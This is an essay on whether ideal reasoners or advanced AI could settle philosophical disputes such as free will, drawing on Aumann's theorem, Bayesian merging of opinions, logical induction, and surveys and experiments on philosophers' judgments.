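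Two people may therefore be unable to state a disagreement because they don't have one or because they lack the words for it, and the test can't distinguish these cases. Chalmers has no foolproof way to distinguish them either, but he suggests looking for concepts that philosophers keep using to explain others but never manage to explain. He also argues that if we can coherently imagine a creature that does everything a mouse does and feels nothing, then questions about consciousness go beyond questions about what a creature does. Someone who agrees with Dennett will deny that we can coherently imagine this, so the argument is unlikely to persuade people who don't already accept its conclusion.

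Whether a dispute is verbal can therefore itself become a philosophical dispute. Sider treats existence as something like a fundamental concept, and Hirsch does not. Marsh (2010), in *Is the Hirsch–Sider Dispute Merely Verbal?*, argues that this disagreement is merely verbal by Hirsch's own standard. The two can be taken to mean different things by a good "interpretation" of what people say. Hirsch's kind mainly makes people's statements come out true, while Sider's mainly matches their words to the structure of the world. Each could therefore interpret the other as speaking truly. Marsh takes this as a sign that the standard may be faulty. It would at least be awkward for Hirsch to call his critics mistaken if his own standard implies that they are right.

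Chalmers expects that repeated use of his method would leave philosophers with disputes over bedrock concepts and disputes about which concepts are bedrock. If they could settle those, he thinks, they could answer all the other important questions, but the remaining disputes are as hard as any in philosophy. Two reasoners could apply the method fully and without mistakes and still disagree about the mouse, one siding with Dennett and the other with Chalmers.

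Which words count as the last ones also depends on the language. Chalmers says that the judgment that a dispute has reached bedrock is almost always tentative, because there may be an underlying notion that nobody has found yet. A reasoner with concepts that humans lack might say in simpler terms what the two people disagree about when they argue over whether a mouse is conscious, and then the test could start again.

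## Whether perfect reasoning would force agreement

Suppose a compatibilist and a libertarian have stopped using the word "free" and still disagree about whether Clara deserves to suffer for stealing the bicycle. If there is a fact about this and only the limits of human minds keep us from finding it, every perfect reasoner would find it. Anti-realists think that two perfect reasoners could disagree because they have different values. But even if there is a fact, perfect reasoners could disagree about it because they started with different opinions about what is likely.

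Mathematicians and economists have proved several theorems about when perfect reasoners would agree. The theorems represent opinions as probabilities. A reasoner's prior is the probability she gives a claim before considering the evidence at hand, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. In most of these theorems, a perfect reasoner is a Bayesian, meaning that her probabilities obey the laws of probability and she uses Bayes' rule to get from prior to posterior.

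### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves the best-known result. If two people have the same prior but different private evidence, and their posteriors q₁ and q₂ for some claim A are common knowledge, then q₁ = q₂. "Common knowledge" means that both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. They can reach common knowledge by telling each other their probabilities, as long as they trust each other.

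The proof assumes that two people have the same prior and that their posterior probabilities for A, q₁ and q₂, are common knowledge. Let E be everything that is common knowledge between them. E covers several possible cases, which differ in what the first person has privately learned. Her posterior is q₁ in every case, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of A given E is an average of her posteriors across these cases, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning about the second person shows that it is q₂. Since they share a prior, they have the same probability for A given E, so q₁ equals q₂.

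Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Aumann gives an example that can be retold with cards. A dealer picks one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Mira and Tom consider the claim that it is a 1 or a 4. The dealer tells Mira only whether the card is in the low pair (1 or 2) or the high pair (3 or 4), and he tells Tom only whether it is the 4. Both know these rules.

The card is the 1. Mira knows that it is a 1 or a 2, so she gives the claim a probability of one half. Tom knows only that it isn't the 4, so he gives it one third. Each can work out the other's probability, so they know that they disagree, and neither has made a mistake. But Tom can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, Mira would not know his probability.

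Tom now announces "one third", so Mira learns that the card isn't the 4. If the dealer had told her "high pair", she would now be certain that the card was the 3 and that the claim was false. When she says "one half" again, Tom realises that the card is low, and he moves to one half too. They now agree, though neither has told the other what the dealer said.

Econlib (2015) quotes a summary by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who stress that knowing someone's opinion can be enough to remove any disagreement that comes from having different information. They also note that Aumann's result required many strong assumptions.

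Peter van Inwagen described a disagreement of this kind with David Lewis about free will. Van Inwagen thought that determinism rules out free will. Lewis, whose ability he greatly admired and who knew all his arguments, thought that it doesn't. Van Inwagen was tempted to suppose that he had some insight he could not put into words. If the two men had the same prior, such an insight would not justify a lasting disagreement. Lewis's firm opposition would be evidence that he had an insight too, and they should have kept comparing how confident they were until they agreed. If their priors differed, the theorem does not apply.

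A lot therefore depends on the assumption of a common prior. Aumann credits John Harsanyi with the argument for it, which is that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admits that his theorem could count against this, because people who respect each other do disagree. But he doesn't think this evidence is conclusive, since they may suspect each other of systematic bias. He adds that comparing probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if the difference between two people's priors is "innate".

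Philosophers already share most of their information, since they publish their arguments and read one another's. Exchanging opinions would therefore reveal less to them than it does in the card game. Much of their remaining disagreement must come from mistakes or from different priors, and perfect reasoning would remove only the mistakes.

### Different priors and the same evidence

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that shared evidence can move people with different priors toward agreement. *Merging of Opinions*, on the economics lecture site QuantEcon, contrasts their theorem with Aumann's, in which people have the same prior but different information.

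Two people watch the same endless stream of observations. Let P and Q be their probabilities for everything that could happen in it. After n observations, compare the probabilities they now give to each possible future event A, and let dₙ be the largest gap:

dₙ = largest value of |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)|

If neither person gives a probability of zero to anything the other thinks possible, each should be certain in advance that dₙ will shrink towards zero. Parmigiani (2012) puts this informally in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

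Suppose Mira thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, which is odds of 4 to 1, and Tom thinks it is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then make five independent observations, and agree that each was three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes's rule, each observation multiplies their odds by 3, so all five multiply them by 243. Mira's odds become 972 to 1, or 99.9%, and Tom's become about 61 to 1, or 98.4%. The gap between them has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 1.5.

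The evidence has not removed the difference between their priors. Mira's odds were 16 times Tom's at the start and are still 16 times Tom's. They nearly agree because the evidence is strong enough to make that difference unimportant. The result changes a great deal if the evidence is of another kind:

| Evidence | Mira's odds for the claim | Tom's odds for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
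| Five independent observations, each favouring the claim 3 to 1 | 972 to 1 | about 61 to 1 |
| Five reports of a single such observation | 12 to 1 | 3 to 4 |
| Any number of observations with no bearing on the claim | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Five observations that Mira reads as 3 to 1 for the claim and Tom as 3 to 1 against | 972 to 1 | 1 to 972 |

Merging can also be slow, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem puts no limit on how long it takes. QuantEcon simulated two people watching a coin that landed heads 65% of the time. One began by giving heads an 11% chance and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss were about one percentage point apart. But dₙ had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, so there was still some event involving future tosses to which they gave probabilities 23 points apart. Strictly, a different theorem explains why people merge when the coin's bias is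 fixed, as it was here.

The condition about not ruling things out is necessary. If Tom gives a claim a probability of zero, his odds stay at zero however many times he multiplies them by 3. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that merging is essentially impossible without some such condition.

The condition is also stricter than it sounds, because two people can both seem reasonable and still fail to meet it. Suppose Tom is sure that a coin is exactly fair, while Mira spreads her confidence smoothly over every possible bias. She therefore gives each exact bias, including one half, a probability of zero. Even if the coin is fair and their forecasts for the next toss converge, they will never agree about whether the share of heads will settle at exactly one half.

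### Which case philosophy resembles

The part of the free will debate that neuroscientists could settle, whether earlier events fix people's choices, resembles the second row of the table.

The disagreement between compatibilists and their opponents is more like the fourth row. Both sides can expect exactly the same brain scans and behaviour from Clara. Blackwell and Dubins's guarantee covers only forecasts of the shared observations, so two perfect reasoners could agree on every forecast and still assign compatibilism probabilities of 80% and 20%.

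Many philosophers would object that people's judgments about particular cases are evidence. If most people think Clara acted freely even though the past had fixed her choice, that seems to support compatibilism. But people can also disagree about what such judgments show, which makes the last row of the table possible.

Suppose anthropologists ask people in one society after another about cases like Clara's. Mira thinks people are fairly good at recognising freedom. She gives each society a 75% chance of saying that Clara was free if compatibilism is true, and a 25% chance if it is false. Tom thinks people are most eager to call an act free when they need an excuse for a punishment that nobody deserves, so he reverses the two figures. The first five societies all say that Clara was free. Mira is now almost certain that compatibilism is true, and Tom is almost certain that it is false.

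Neither has broken a rule of probability. Before the first visit, both gave a 65% chance that the society would call Clara free. Their forecasts stayed identical after each answer, even as they moved to opposite extremes on the philosophical question.

Tom's reading is odd, and psychologists could test it by checking whether a wish to punish makes people more likely to call an act free. But if they found that it did, Mira could say that the wish distorts a real ability to recognise freedom. Measuring how good people are at recognising freedom would require another way to tell which acts are free, which is what philosophers disagree about.

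Philosophers can also count the same evidence more than once. A philosopher may have five arguments for compatibilism that all rely on the intuition that acting on one's own reasons is enough for freedom. She is like someone with five reports of one observation, so her arguments together should raise Tom's odds for compatibilism only from 1:4 to 3:4.

### Questions that need no observations

Philosophers spend more time on arguments than on observations, and ordinary probability theory handles arguments badly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, arithmetic guarantees it, so it holds in every possible situation in which 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, so she can't start out unsure of the digit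 and become sure by calculating it.

Perfect Bayesians agree about everything that logic alone can settle, but only because the theory assumes they know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. No real reasoner knows all of these, and no computer could, because Church and Turing showed that no general method can determine which statements are provable. A better model would describe a reasoner who learns such consequences by thinking.

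Logical induction is such a model:

1. A slow but reliable prover works from a fixed set of axioms and announces theorems one after another.
2. Each day, the reasoner gives every statement a probability, which serves as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true.
3. Imaginary traders buy and sell these tickets, using any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast.
4. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

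A reasoner who always priced a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would fail, because a trader could buy one ticket a day forever and make 50 cents on each once the prover had announced the theorem.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that passes this test. They also proved that the probability any passing reasoner assigns to a statement approaches a limit. That limit is 1 if the axioms prove the statement, 0 if they refute it, and strictly between 0 and 1 if they do neither.

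A logical inductor also learns patterns before it has the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one. Likewise, if the late digits of π are too hard to predict, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7.

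Two logical inductors with the same axioms will eventually agree about everything the axioms can prove or refute. This includes a fair number of philosophical questions, such as whether determinism rules out freedom under a given exact definition of freedom. In this sense, arguments can bring reasoners to agree without any new observations.

The guarantee has no time limit, though. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program could work out in advance how long a logical inductor will need to become confident of each theorem, because such a program would provide the general method that Church and Turing ruled out. A logical inductor would still count as one if someone set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day, since only its long-run behaviour matters. Two logical inductors could therefore disagree about a theorem for any length of time. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

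The theorems also don't determine what probability an inductor should give to a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so two inductors could settle on different probabilities. Inductors also depend on the axioms they are given. A compatibilist and a libertarian would supply different axioms about freedom, and each inductor would correctly derive what followed from its own.

They could instead use only axioms that both accept. If those axioms proved that Clara acted freely, the libertarian's position would be inconsistent, and if they proved that she didn't, the compatibilist's would be. A better reasoner might find such a contradiction that everyone has missed, which is probably the best hope of settling the question by logic alone. But if both positions are consistent, the shared axioms neither prove nor disprove that Clara acted freely.

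### One rational response or several

The theorems do not guarantee agreement when priors or axioms differ, and philosophers disagree about whether perfect reasoners could differ in this way. According to the uniqueness thesis, any body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude to a claim. Harsanyi's argument for common priors amounts to a version of this thesis. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational attitude.

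Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005 with an argument about a murder trial. Suppose the evidence would allow a rational juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. White asks why she should bother to weigh the evidence. She could instead take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random, and whichever she got would be rational. That seems absurd, so he concludes that the evidence cannot permit both beliefs.

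Miriam Schoenfield replied in 2014 that the juror has standards for weighing evidence and thinks they tend to lead to the truth. By those standards, the pill has a good chance of giving her a false belief, so she has a reason not to take it. This explains why permissivists needn't treat beliefs as arbitrary. It is less clear why the juror should keep trusting her standards once she accepts that other standards are just as rational and would have led her to the opposite verdict.

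Defenders of uniqueness also need to explain where the one correct prior comes from. Treating all possibilities equally until evidence favours one of them doesn't settle the prior, because the result depends on how the possibilities are described. For example, if a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, treating all lengths equally gives a one-half chance that the next cube has sides shorter than 1 centimetre. Treating all volumes equally gives a chance of one eighth, because a 1-centimetre cube has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre and the largest has a volume of 8. Giving simpler hypotheses a higher prior has a similar problem, because which hypothesis is simpler can depend on whether people describe the world in terms of "green" or "grue".

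Differing priors about cubes hardly matter in practice, because people can measure a few hundred cubes and the evidence will overwhelm their priors. Differing priors about free will could matter a great deal if no such evidence is available. A more capable reasoner might still find a rule for choosing priors, since the failure to find one so far doesn't prove that none exists.

Even if uniqueness is true, it guarantees only that perfect reasoners would agree, not that they would resolve the dispute. The one rational response to all the arguments about free will might be to be 55% confident in compatibilism. Every perfect reasoner would then hold that same confidence, and whether compatibilism is true would remain unsettled.

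Permissivism does not have to mean deep disagreement. If the evidence allows any probability between 70% and 90%, perfect reasoners will differ in confidence but all favour the same side. They will take opposite sides only if the permitted range extends well above and below 50%, as it does for White's jurors. A permissivist who accepts only small differences could deny that the evidence in that case permits such a wide range.

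### Working out every truth from a few

In *Constructing the World* (2012), Chalmers argues that an ideal reasoner could work out every truth from a limited set of base truths. He starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of an intellect that knows the laws of nature and the position of every particle, and can calculate everything else. Chalmers thinks physical information would not be enough, so he adds all the truths about conscious experience, some facts that tell the reasoner who she is and what time it is, and a statement that nothing exists beyond what the list requires. The resulting claim, which he calls a scrutability thesis, is that for every truth T, an ideal reasoner could know without further observation that if the base truths hold, then T holds.

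To make this plausible, he imagines a device called a Cosmoscope, which stores all the base truths and lets its user zoom in on any place and time. A user could find out whether a glass contains water or who committed an unsolved murder. She could also examine Clara's theft from every angle, including how it felt to Clara and what was happening in her brain. If she still didn't know whether Clara had acted freely, she would have nothing left to look up and would have to reason from what she had already learned.

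Chalmers expects ideal reasoning to reach the answer to a philosophical question if there is one. People already do something similar on a small scale. When they hear a detailed story about someone whose belief is true only by luck, they can usually tell without more data that she doesn't have knowledge.

If Chalmers is right, two ideal reasoners with the same complete base would both know whether Clara acted freely, assuming there is a fact about it, so they would agree. But Chalmers's ideal reasoner is far beyond any machine. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that includes enough arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Chalmers replies that an ideal reasoner need not be restricted to such a set and might, for example, check infinitely many numbers one at a time. A reasoner could be much more capable than any human and still be unable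 to do this.

The base also contains the answers to some of the questions philosophers most want to settle. Someone with the Cosmoscope wouldn't need to work out whether a mouse is conscious, for example, because the list of truths about experience would already include the answer. Chalmers allows that moral truths could also go into the base if they didn't follow from the rest. We therefore learn less from the thesis about disputes over consciousness, and possibly ethics, than about disputes over free will.

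### Stable positions and their prices

David Lewis, by contrast, wrote in the first volume of his *Philosophical Papers* (1983) that philosophical theories are hardly ever refuted conclusively. A theory can survive a good objection, but its defenders have to accept something they would rather deny. A person reaches a reflective equilibrium when she has adjusted her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Lewis thought philosophers' shared task was to find out which equilibria can withstand examination.

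Three claims about Clara show how there can be more than one:

1. Clara deserves blame for the theft.
2. Nobody deserves blame for an act that the distant past made inevitable.
3. The distant past made Clara's theft inevitable.

These claims can't all be true. A compatibilist can reject the second, but then has to blame Clara for something that was certain before she was born. A libertarian can reject the third, but then his view about whom to blame commits him to a view about how nature works. Someone who denies free will can reject the first, and will probably have to stop blaming anyone for anything. All three views can be consistent, and which one a person reaches will depend on which claims she found most convincing to begin with.

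Lewis did not think this made philosophical truth relative. When two people reach different equilibria, it may be that neither has made a mistake of method, but he insisted that at least one has made a mistake of fact. He therefore differs from the anti-realist, and also from Chalmers, whose ideal reasoner could always discover who was wrong.

Helen Beebee argued in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy* (2018) that philosophers should not believe their own philosophical theories, because able philosophers disagree so widely. They can still accept a theory in the sense of working within it and defending it, much as a scientist might use a theory of particles without believing that the particles exist. Finding the equilibria that withstand examination would then be a worthwhile aim in itself, even if nobody could tell which one was true.

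Chalmers's and Lewis's accounts differ on what reason can do once a person's views are consistent. If it can show which premise is true, perfect reasoners will leave the false equilibria, but if it can only show which views fit together, they may stay where they are. People who insist that the drawbacks of blaming Clara are plainly too great, or plainly worth accepting, are relying on an ability to tell which premise is true. Others report the opposite verdict with equal confidence, which is some evidence that humans lack this ability or have it only weakly, but not much evidence about other minds.

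Even if Lewis was right, a more capable reasoner could work out what someone must accept to hold each known position, and would probably rule some positions out. Lewis allowed that Gödel may have conclusively refuted a theory, and that Edmund Gettier may have done so with his counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. But the reasoner might also discover consistent positions that no human has thought of, which would give philosophers more to disagree about.

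## Whether better human reasoners agree more

If philosophical disputes last because people reason too poorly to settle them, people who reason better or know the subject better should agree more. Researchers have compared philosophers' answers eleven years apart, specialists with other philosophers, and high scorers on a reasoning test with low scorers. They have also tested whether training in philosophy protects people from irrelevant influences, such as the order of the questions.

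### Eleven more years of philosophy

The 2020 PhilPapers survey repeated the questions from 2009. Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 answers of 931 philosophers, from 99 mostly leading departments, with the 2020 answers of 648 philosophers from a similar set of departments.

Support for compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8%, while support for libertarianism fell from 13.7% to 12.8% and for the denial of free will from 12.2% to 10.0%. Changes this small could easily occur by chance in samples of this size. Even if the rise is real and continues at the same pace, compatibilism won't reach 90% until about 2100.

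Philosophers did not generally move towards whichever view was already ahead. Across 29 of the repeated questions, the view that led in 2009 gained ground on the other listed answers in 13 cases and lost ground in 16. For example, moral realism gained ground, while classical logic, the standard textbook system, lost ground.

The views of philosophers who answered both surveys changed about as much as those of the departments, with most answers gaining or losing less than two percentage points relative to the others. These are net figures, so people who switched sides in opposite directions would cancel out. Much of the difference between the departmental and individual changes came from younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey. A department's views can therefore shift through hiring, even if nobody in it changes their mind.

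Eleven years is a short time for questions this old, and philosophers in 2020 had more articles to read but were no better at reasoning than those in 2009. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether more work at the present rate brings agreement, and there is little sign that it does.

### Specialists

Specialists have had more practice with a question than other philosophers. They agree among themselves more than their colleagues do on some questions and less on others. The percentages below, from the 2020 survey, leave out people who chose none of the listed answers.

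| View | Specialists who hold it | Other philosophers who hold it |
|---|---|---|
| In Newcomb's problem, take both boxes | 77% of decision theorists | 54% |
| Aesthetic value is objective | 75% of aestheticians | 53% |
| God exists | 78% of philosophers of religion | 17% |
| Classical logic is correct | 54% of logicians | 73% |
| Whether someone "knows" something depends partly on the context of the claim | 50% of epistemologists | 71% |

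Newcomb's problem offers the most encouraging evidence that expertise brings agreement. A predictor who is almost always right has set out two boxes, and you can take either the closed box or both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million only if she predicted that you would take it alone. People who take both boxes reason that the money is already in place, so taking the extra $1,000 can't hurt. People who take only the closed box point out that those who do so nearly always get the $1 million. Decision theorists, who study such choices, are much closer to agreement on this problem than other philosophers. They may understand an argument that others miss, or they may have learned the answer from their teachers.

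Logicians are also an awkward case for the hope that better reasoners agree more. They are among the most technically skilled philosophers and can check one another's proofs, but a proof shows what follows within a system of logic. The survey question was which system is right, and knowing the rival systems well seems to make that harder to settle.

Philosophers of religion agree about God's existence roughly as much as other philosophers do, but most of them are theists and most of the others are not. Their expertise may have persuaded them that God exists, or they may have chosen the field because they already believed. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 philosophers are theists before anyone chooses a speciality, and that 35 of them go into philosophy of religion along with 10 of the other 800. If nobody changes their mind, 78% of the specialists and 17% of everyone else will be theists, just as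 in the survey. The survey therefore gives no reason to think expertise changed anyone's view, though selection may not be the whole explanation. To find out, researchers would have to ask students what they believe before they specialise and again years later.

On free will, Bourget and Chalmers report no significant difference between specialists and other philosophers. The specialists may be divided in much the same way as everyone else, or there may have been too few of them to reveal a difference.

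### Scores on a reasoning test

Specialisation reflects interest as well as skill, so a direct measure of reasoning would be more useful. In *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, Byrd (2022) used tests of cognitive reflection, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer that a moment's thought would correct. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

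Byrd ran two studies, with 594 and 705 participants. Both included philosophers and people without graduate training in philosophy. Participants took a position on 19 questions from the 2009 PhilPapers survey, with plainer wording for people outside the field. The second study added a new 14-item test, with items that were less familiar and mostly non-mathematical.

People with better scores were slightly more likely to be compatibilists. The correlation was 0.08 in the first study and 0.11 with the new test in the second, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If people were evenly split overall, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that roughly 55% of the better-scoring half were compatibilists, compared with 45% of the other half. In the first study, the link disappeared once Byrd accounted for whether people were citizens of a Western, educated, industrialised, rich and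 democratic country.

The strongest link was with atheism, at 0.35 in the second study but only 0.08 in the first. Scores had almost no relation to whether people preferred consequentialism or deontology.

In the second study, eight of the 19 views were linked to scores on the new test strongly enough to pass a strict check against chance, but views on free will were not among them. After allowing for philosophical training, numerical skill, personality, gender and several other factors, Byrd found that reflection still predicted three views: those about God, about whether science describes the fundamental nature of the world, and about how names refer. The result for names is puzzling, because giving more correct answers and giving more of the tempting wrong answers both predicted the same view. Nearly every answer was one or the other, so one score falls almost exactly as the other rises,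 which makes their effects hard to separate statistically.

A philosopher's other beliefs seem to matter much more than her test score. In the 2020 survey, the correlation between theism and libertarianism about free will was 0.45. This fits the idea that philosophers read the same arguments with different priors. But it doesn't show whether belief in God leads people to libertarianism, the reverse, or neither.

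The original three-item test also does little to distinguish the best reasoners from other good ones. Byrd's first group averaged 2.3 correct answers out of 3, compared with 1.0 among New Haven residents in an earlier study. A harder test might reveal stronger links. But this group still disagrees about free will despite scoring much higher than the public, so avoiding the kind of mistake the test measures is not enough to settle the question.

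### The order and wording of moral cases

A person's answer to a moral question shouldn't depend on which question came before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether order influences philosophers less than other people. One pair of cases came from the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a man into its path. People who see Push first tend to condemn both acts, while those who see Switch first tend to accept diverting the boxcar and still condemn the push. The order of cases affected philosophers about as much as the two comparison groups.

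The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted, though a later study found no sign of this effect. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them, which would justify treating Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, but only 46% after seeing Push first. When the same researchers tried again three years later, the figures were 59% and 62%.

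The effect of order on judgments about the cases themselves held up much better. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider other versions of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of cases influenced them just as much.

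Expertise in ethics didn't reduce the effect of question order either. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same moral rating when Switch came first, and 56% when it came second. Among other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The larger difference among the ethicists could be chance, since this comparison included only 99 of them, but there is no sign that order affected them less.

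The second experiment also tested the effect of wording. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79% when they were described in terms of deaths. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

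David Mandel has suggested that such answers could be reasonable, because people may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario each person saw. Instead, people's second answers moved towards what they would have said under the first wording. Experts who knew the classic experiment would also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

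Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that later work has confirmed the findings on question order. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, for example, among respondents who would not push the man, 67% would divert the trolley if they were asked about pushing first, and 84% if they were asked about it afterwards. The 2009 survey had no question about pushing, so this order effect may help explain why support for diverting the trolley fell from 75% to 67% among people who took both surveys, the largest change in their answers.

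The trolley cases may be unusually sensitive to question order, though. Bourget and Chalmers checked nine other pairs of related questions, including one about God and one about consciousness, and found no reliable effect. Unstable judgments about trolley cases therefore can't explain most philosophical disagreement.

There is some evidence of a similar problem with free will. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that personality predicted judgments even among people with verified expertise in the debate. But a broader survey of 314 philosophers found little or no link between personality and philosophical views.

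A reasoner whose choices didn't depend on how the options were worded would avoid a mistake that trained philosophers make. It would still have to choose between the certain rescue and the gamble, and it could consistently choose either one. Removing the bias would make its judgments more stable but wouldn't show which choice was correct.

### What differences among people can show

Two signs of better reasoning are linked to opposite views on whether God exists. People with higher reflection scores are more likely to be atheists, while philosophers who specialise in the question are more likely to be theists. At least one of these signs is a poor guide to the truth here. Byrd suggests that reflective people may question whatever view is dominant around them, which would fit the weaker link between reflection and atheism in less religious societies. If so, the correlation might result more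 from where people live than from reflection leading them to the truth about God.

The four diagnoses would have led us to expect different results:

| Diagnosis | Result that would have supported it | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Human minds are too weak | Agreement rises with ability, practice and specialisation | No general rise, though specialists agree more on a few questions |
| Philosophy lacks ways to check its answers | Training without clear feedback leaves biases in place and brings little agreement | Largely this, at least for the moral cases |
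| There is no fact to find | Abler people stay divided over values, or stop believing in objective answers | Division over ethical theories, but no move towards moral anti-realism |
| The parties use words differently | People who know a debate well drop the question or turn out to agree | No clear sign of this for free will |

The results fit the feedback diagnosis best. Philosophers rarely learn whether a moral judgment was correct, and Kahneman and Klein would expect practice to do little good without such feedback. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce the biases that reflection and general training had failed to reduce. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody in these studies gave philosophers better feedback to see whether they would then agree.

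The results are some evidence that a little more care or practice would not settle the big philosophical questions. They are hardly any evidence that a far more capable mind would also fail, because all the participants were human, and the gap between an average philosopher and an excellent one may be tiny compared with the gap between either and such a mind.

Suppose researchers asked people to guess the 87,653rd digit of π without writing anything down. The best mental arithmeticians would agree with one another no more often than other people would, because the calculation is far too hard for all of them. An ordinary computer could find the digit in moments, but a researcher who looked only at the people's answers might conclude that arithmetical ability is irrelevant to the question.

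## Whether skill on checkable questions carries over to philosophy

A question is checkable if people can test proposed answers by proof, experiment or later events. AI systems already surpass people on many such questions, including some of the hardest in mathematics. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use the term "conceptual" for questions like whether Clara deserves blame for stealing the bicycle. Such questions have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by weighing arguments.

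If people fail at conceptual questions because they reason too weakly, a system that has become a far better reasoner through mathematics should also do better on free will. But if the cause is that people get no feedback on their mistakes, the system may be skilled only at the kinds of questions on which it got feedback.

### Knowledge that evolution did not aim at

In the Forethought essay, Bentham's Bulldog argues that the skill may well carry over, because something similar happened in human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, and solving Newcomb's problem didn't help with either. But selection also favoured general intelligence, which people then used to do philosophy. Developers who want AI to think clearly about difficult subjects are aiming for something much closer to philosophical ability than what evolution selected for.

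The argument assumes that people know some things they cannot check. For example, they know that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished, and that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with false traces of a past. Bentham's Bulldog adds harder cases, such as knowing that it is wrong to rank populations by average welfare.

The easy examples resemble questions whose answers people do check. Someone who blames leprechauns for missing soup will usually be bad at finding out who ate it. Everyday life therefore gives people practice in rejecting needless explanations, but not in judging whether determinism rules out blame.

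The harder examples are more relevant, but people dispute some of them. One is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and make her forget any earlier waking. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that when she wakes, she should think the chance of heads is one third. Philosophers who say one half can be just as confident, and at most one side knows the answer. Readers who disagree with Bentham's Bulldog can substitute their own example, but then each reader's evidence that people can do philosophy depends on judging that other people got it wrong.

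Sharon Street started from the same fact about evolution but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about ethics, that evolved values would match independent moral truths only by an extraordinary coincidence. Bentham's Bulldog is confident that people know some philosophical truths, and infers that general reasoning must be able to reach them. Someone who doubts that people know any has little reason to accept the analogy.

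In Bentham's Bulldog's personal judgment, the odds are "maybe 60%" that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. The estimate is about moral questions rather than philosophy as a whole, and it doesn't cover whether or when anyone will build such an AI. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that even an AI that missed the right answers would probably come closer to them than people do. Bentham's Bulldog is undecided about whether superintelligent AI would be good at philosophy without special effort from its developers.

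### Wrong starting points

Bentham's Bulldog also raises the serious worry that reasoning may only make a person's beliefs more coherent, in which case someone with the wrong starting points would stay wrong.

Training on mathematics could make an AI system better at reasoning without correcting its philosophical errors. Suppose a model starts with a false hunch about prime numbers and another about blame. The hunch about primes leads it to write proofs that a proof checker rejects, so training weakens that hunch. The hunch about blame never causes a proof to fail, so training leaves it unchanged, even as the model gets much better at working out what follows from its beliefs.

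Skill at finding gaps in proofs would probably help a model find gaps in arguments about Clara, and the model might notice that its view of blame conflicts with something else it accepts. It would then have to decide which belief to give up, and it would not have learned how to do that from mathematics.

One reply is that the training might also improve the starting points. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and that a superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't. This could matter for the Repugnant Conclusion, on which about 105 million lives barely worth living are better than 100 excellent ones. If people reject this only because they can't picture 105 million lives, a system without that limitation might accept it. But people may instead think that no number of lives barely worth living can make up for the loss of excellent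 ones, and a system that could picture every life could still agree with them.

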